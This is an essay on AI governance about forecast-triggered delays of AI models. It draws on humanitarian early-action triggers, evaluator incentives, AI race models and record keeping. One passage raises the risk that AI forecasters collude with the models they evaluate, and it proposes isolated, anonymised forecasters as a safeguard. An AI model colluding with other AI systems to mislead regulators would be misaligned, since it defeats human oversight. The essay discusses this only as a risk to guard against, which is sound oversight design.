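Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, surveyed 28 people who work on such schemes and interviewed six. They stress that false alarms are part of a working system. If an agency acts whenever a reliable forecast reaches 75%, up to a quarter of its actions will not be followed by a disaster. The AI agency's 5% trigger is far lower, so up to 95% of its delays could be unnecessary even if every forecast were calibrated. That would make public trust harder to keep. People in aid told Thompson and Gibbins that false alarms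 and missed disasters both damage trust, and that they already struggle to explain either.

An activation in December 2020, when tropical storm Chalane approached Mozambique, looked like a false alarm. The Red Cross plan required a forecast of 120 km/h winds three days before landfall. The forecast was 117 km/h, but local meteorologists expected the storm to strengthen, and officials acted. They gave 1,500 households shelter kits and water purification tablets. Chalane did less damage than forecast.

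*The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’*, a review from Anticipation Hub, concludes that the effort was worth it. Some houses still suffered damage, but when Cyclone Eloise hit the same districts weeks later, families prepared again using what they had received and learned. Two people from the Red Cross movement, which ran the operation, wrote the review, so they had an obvious interest in a favorable conclusion. A more independent evaluation of German-funded early action, by the Berlin think tank GPPi, found clear evidence that acting early reduced losses, and found no negative effects.

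These results are encouraging about the method but are little help in estimating the harm from a false alarm about AI. When aid arrives before a storm that fades, poor families still have the tablets and tools. A needless AI delay deprives people of benefits without leaving them anything lasting, unless developers use the time to build better safeguards.

The Chalane decision also shows the tension between fixed triggers and judgement. Thompson and Gibbins find that committees can consider factors that formulas leave out, while fixed triggers are faster and more consistent, and insurers insist on them. Koessler and colleagues want AI risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. A reasonable compromise is to require officials to make a decision within a few days of a trigger being met, and to publish their reasons if they depart from the rule.

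### Incentives to bend the rule

Once a risk forecast can block a product, people will try to influence it. Under Anthropic's bill, developers could pay evaluators, provided the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence. An evaluator who believes the risk is 7% could please a client by reporting 4%, just below the level that triggers restrictions. An agency would need roughly 300 comparable cases to detect this from outcomes alone. Evaluators who raise money by warning about AI are tempted to overstate the risk. Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random would weaken both incentives.

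AI forecasters might collude with the models they evaluate, so Abaluck would use several from different developers and keep secret which ones. They would run in secure facilities with no outside connection and output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Before anyone relied on them, they would have to beat superforecasters and prediction markets on events that come up often, such as release dates and test scores. A good record on release dates is some evidence of skill, though predicting a biological attack is a very different task.

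Developers can also hide evidence, or avoid running the tests that would produce it. Abaluck proposes fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges for deliberate concealment. Developers currently give outside testers much of their access voluntarily. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post points out that Anthropic gave METR, the testing group, employee-level access but could withdraw it if a finding hurt the company. Another reader compares this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter.

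The agency can treat a refusal to grant access as evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose developers of dangerous models refuse access 60% of the time and developers of harmless ones 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 11%, so the agency should order the delay. If developers know this in advance, those with harmless models have a strong reason to grant access.

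Forecasts can also change the events they predict. A published warning might lead a developer to fix the model, or show attackers which model to try. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging a forecast's harm by comparing what happens if forecasters publish it with what happens if they don't. Abaluck welcomes it when developers respond by becoming more careful. If a developer fixes the model and no attack follows, the agency shouldn't count the warning as a false alarm, because the condition in the forecast no longer held.

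Fear of blame can lead officials to depart from the public interest. The 5% threshold is based on a missed attack being 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If an official expects 100 times as much blame for a missed attack, a threshold of about 1% protects the official best. That is below the 2% base rate, so the official would delay every untested model, at an expected loss of $22 billion each instead of $10 billion. Legislators can give officials some protection by setting a trigger in advance, because an official who followed it can point to the rule.

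Restrictions can also outlive their purpose. If forecasters learn little during a pause, their risk estimate may never fall enough to end it. Setting an expiry date in advance is a simple remedy, already used in disaster planning. In November 2020, the international Red Cross federation approved a disaster plan for Mozambique with a fixed life of five years (IFRC 2022). An AI restriction could likewise expire on a set date unless the agency published a new forecast above the trigger. The agency would then have to justify continuing the restriction, but could keep it in place if the danger remained.

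Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post estimates that the US would need four to six years to pass a law and turn it into an enforceable rule, but a third replies that Congress has passed emergency laws in days. Legislators who write a law within days of a disaster are unlikely to include careful tests for lifting a restriction, which is a good reason to draft those tests beforehand.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

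A forecast that helps one agency can hurt a group of rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

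Take two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2.

- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, cutting safety gains a team no more than it costs. Both choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to make up for it. Each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, and the average risk is 33%.
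- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the other team has no reason to compete. Its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is ahead by only 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster, and the average risk is 42%.

So in this example, more information means more danger, but the pattern doesn't always hold.

| Two teams | No information | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
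|---|---|---|---|
| Capability from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the second row, cutting safety matters more than skill, and the teams mind losing less. Sharing everything is safer here than each team knowing only about itself, but it is still safest when no team knows anything.

The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a team that is slightly behind may still win. When both sides learn each other's strength, they may find they are close and cut safety, or find they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. They cite the race for the atomic bomb, which Einstein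 later said he would have done nothing to support had he known Germany would fail.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants tended to take more risks when they were losing, rather than relax. A developer that learned it was far behind might do the same instead of giving up.

All of these results concern information about who is ahead. A forecast that a technology is dangerous for everyone gives no rival an advantage and may lead them all to be careful. Abaluck's dashboard would mix the two kinds of information, because competitors could also infer from a high probability that one company's AI will soon improve itself that the company is ahead. The regulator could see the figures for each company and publish only a combined figure.

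### Have forecasts changed any decisions?

Rules like these are worth writing only if decision-makers will use forecasts. In April 2026, a well-known amateur forecaster, who had ranked first on Manifold for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, argued that they mostly don't. The critic compared forecasting to blockchain, as a tool whose admirers went looking for problems to solve with it. By the critic's estimate, donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Other causes could show results for their money, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and some 200,000 lives saved from malaria.

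Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that its work had influenced AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and that it had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details were confidential. His clearest public example was a programme at Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, to fund better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon be too easy, and the grant-maker told the institute that this was part of the reason it started the programme. Rosenberg also pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report and in major newspapers.

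One participant in the discussion doubted that the companies' scaling policies were any good, with or without the institute's help. Another objected that influencing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. Rosenberg conceded that the impact had fallen far short of what he had hoped and that it was still difficult to fit forecasts to decision-makers' needs.

The critic is right about the public evidence. Neither side described a documented case in which a forecast led anyone to impose or lift a restriction on an AI system. When US officials ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, they published no probability of an attack. The benchmark programme did involve a real decision, but one about research grants.

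In the running example, a good forecast is worth $4.1 billion, so $100 million would be well spent if it had even a 2.4% chance of producing one such forecast that an agency used. The critic distrusts arguments that multiply a small chance by a large number, because people are bad at estimating small chances. That is a fair objection to the 2.4%, and the best answer would be a record of decisions that forecasts changed.

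### A record of each decision

Disaster agencies already keep part of such a record. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Operations Update* (2025) gives the date a cyclone forecast triggered action in Mozambique, the time available (48 hours), the budget and the number of people to be helped (10,000). But a record of activations doesn't show how often forecasters missed a storm or correctly issued no warning. Thompson and Gibbins found that agencies rarely check their forecasts against the outcomes that matter for their decisions. An AI agency should therefore keep a record of every model it considers, including those it releases.

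| When | What to write down | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Base rate, cost, loss and effectiveness, and the choice the agency would make without a forecast | 2%, $20 billion, $500 billion, 80%; release |
| When the forecast arrives | The exact question, each forecaster's probability and the evidence they saw | A warning; 14% |
| At the decision | The choice, and the reasons for any departure from the rule | A one-year delay |
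| While the restriction lasts | Changes to the model, attempts to misuse similar models, and costs to users | New safeguards, lost services |
| At the end of the horizon | Whether the condition held, whether the event happened, and who judged it | No attack; condition not met |

The first and third rows show whether the forecast changed the decision. For the last row, the agency needs to name a judge in advance, because people may disagree about whether a model was a substantial cause of an attack.

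Even with a complete file, the agency would have to infer the hit rate, because delays prevent some attacks. Out of 1,000 models like the one in the example, it would release the 886 without a warning and see four attacks. It would delay the other 114 without knowing that 16 of them are dangerous. If a delay stops four attacks in five, about three attacks would still happen among the delayed models. Multiplying by five gives roughly 16 dangerous models, for a hit rate of 16 out of 20, or 80%. This works only if the agency knows how effective its delays are and judges far more models than any agency ever will.

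Smaller events can supply some of the missing evidence. Testers can check every model, restricted or not, to see whether people get past its safeguards or whether novices complete a laboratory task with its help. The agency can then calculate how often forecasters predicted those results correctly and how often they raised false alarms.

The agency could also learn from borderline cases. When the forecast probability of a catastrophic attack is exactly 5%, releasing the model and delaying it both have an expected loss of $25 billion, so the agency could choose between them at random without increasing the expected loss, and compare the results over time. Few people would accept a random choice with that much at risk. The method is much more realistic for filters, because each mistake is small and a developer can compare thousands of borderline requests in a day.
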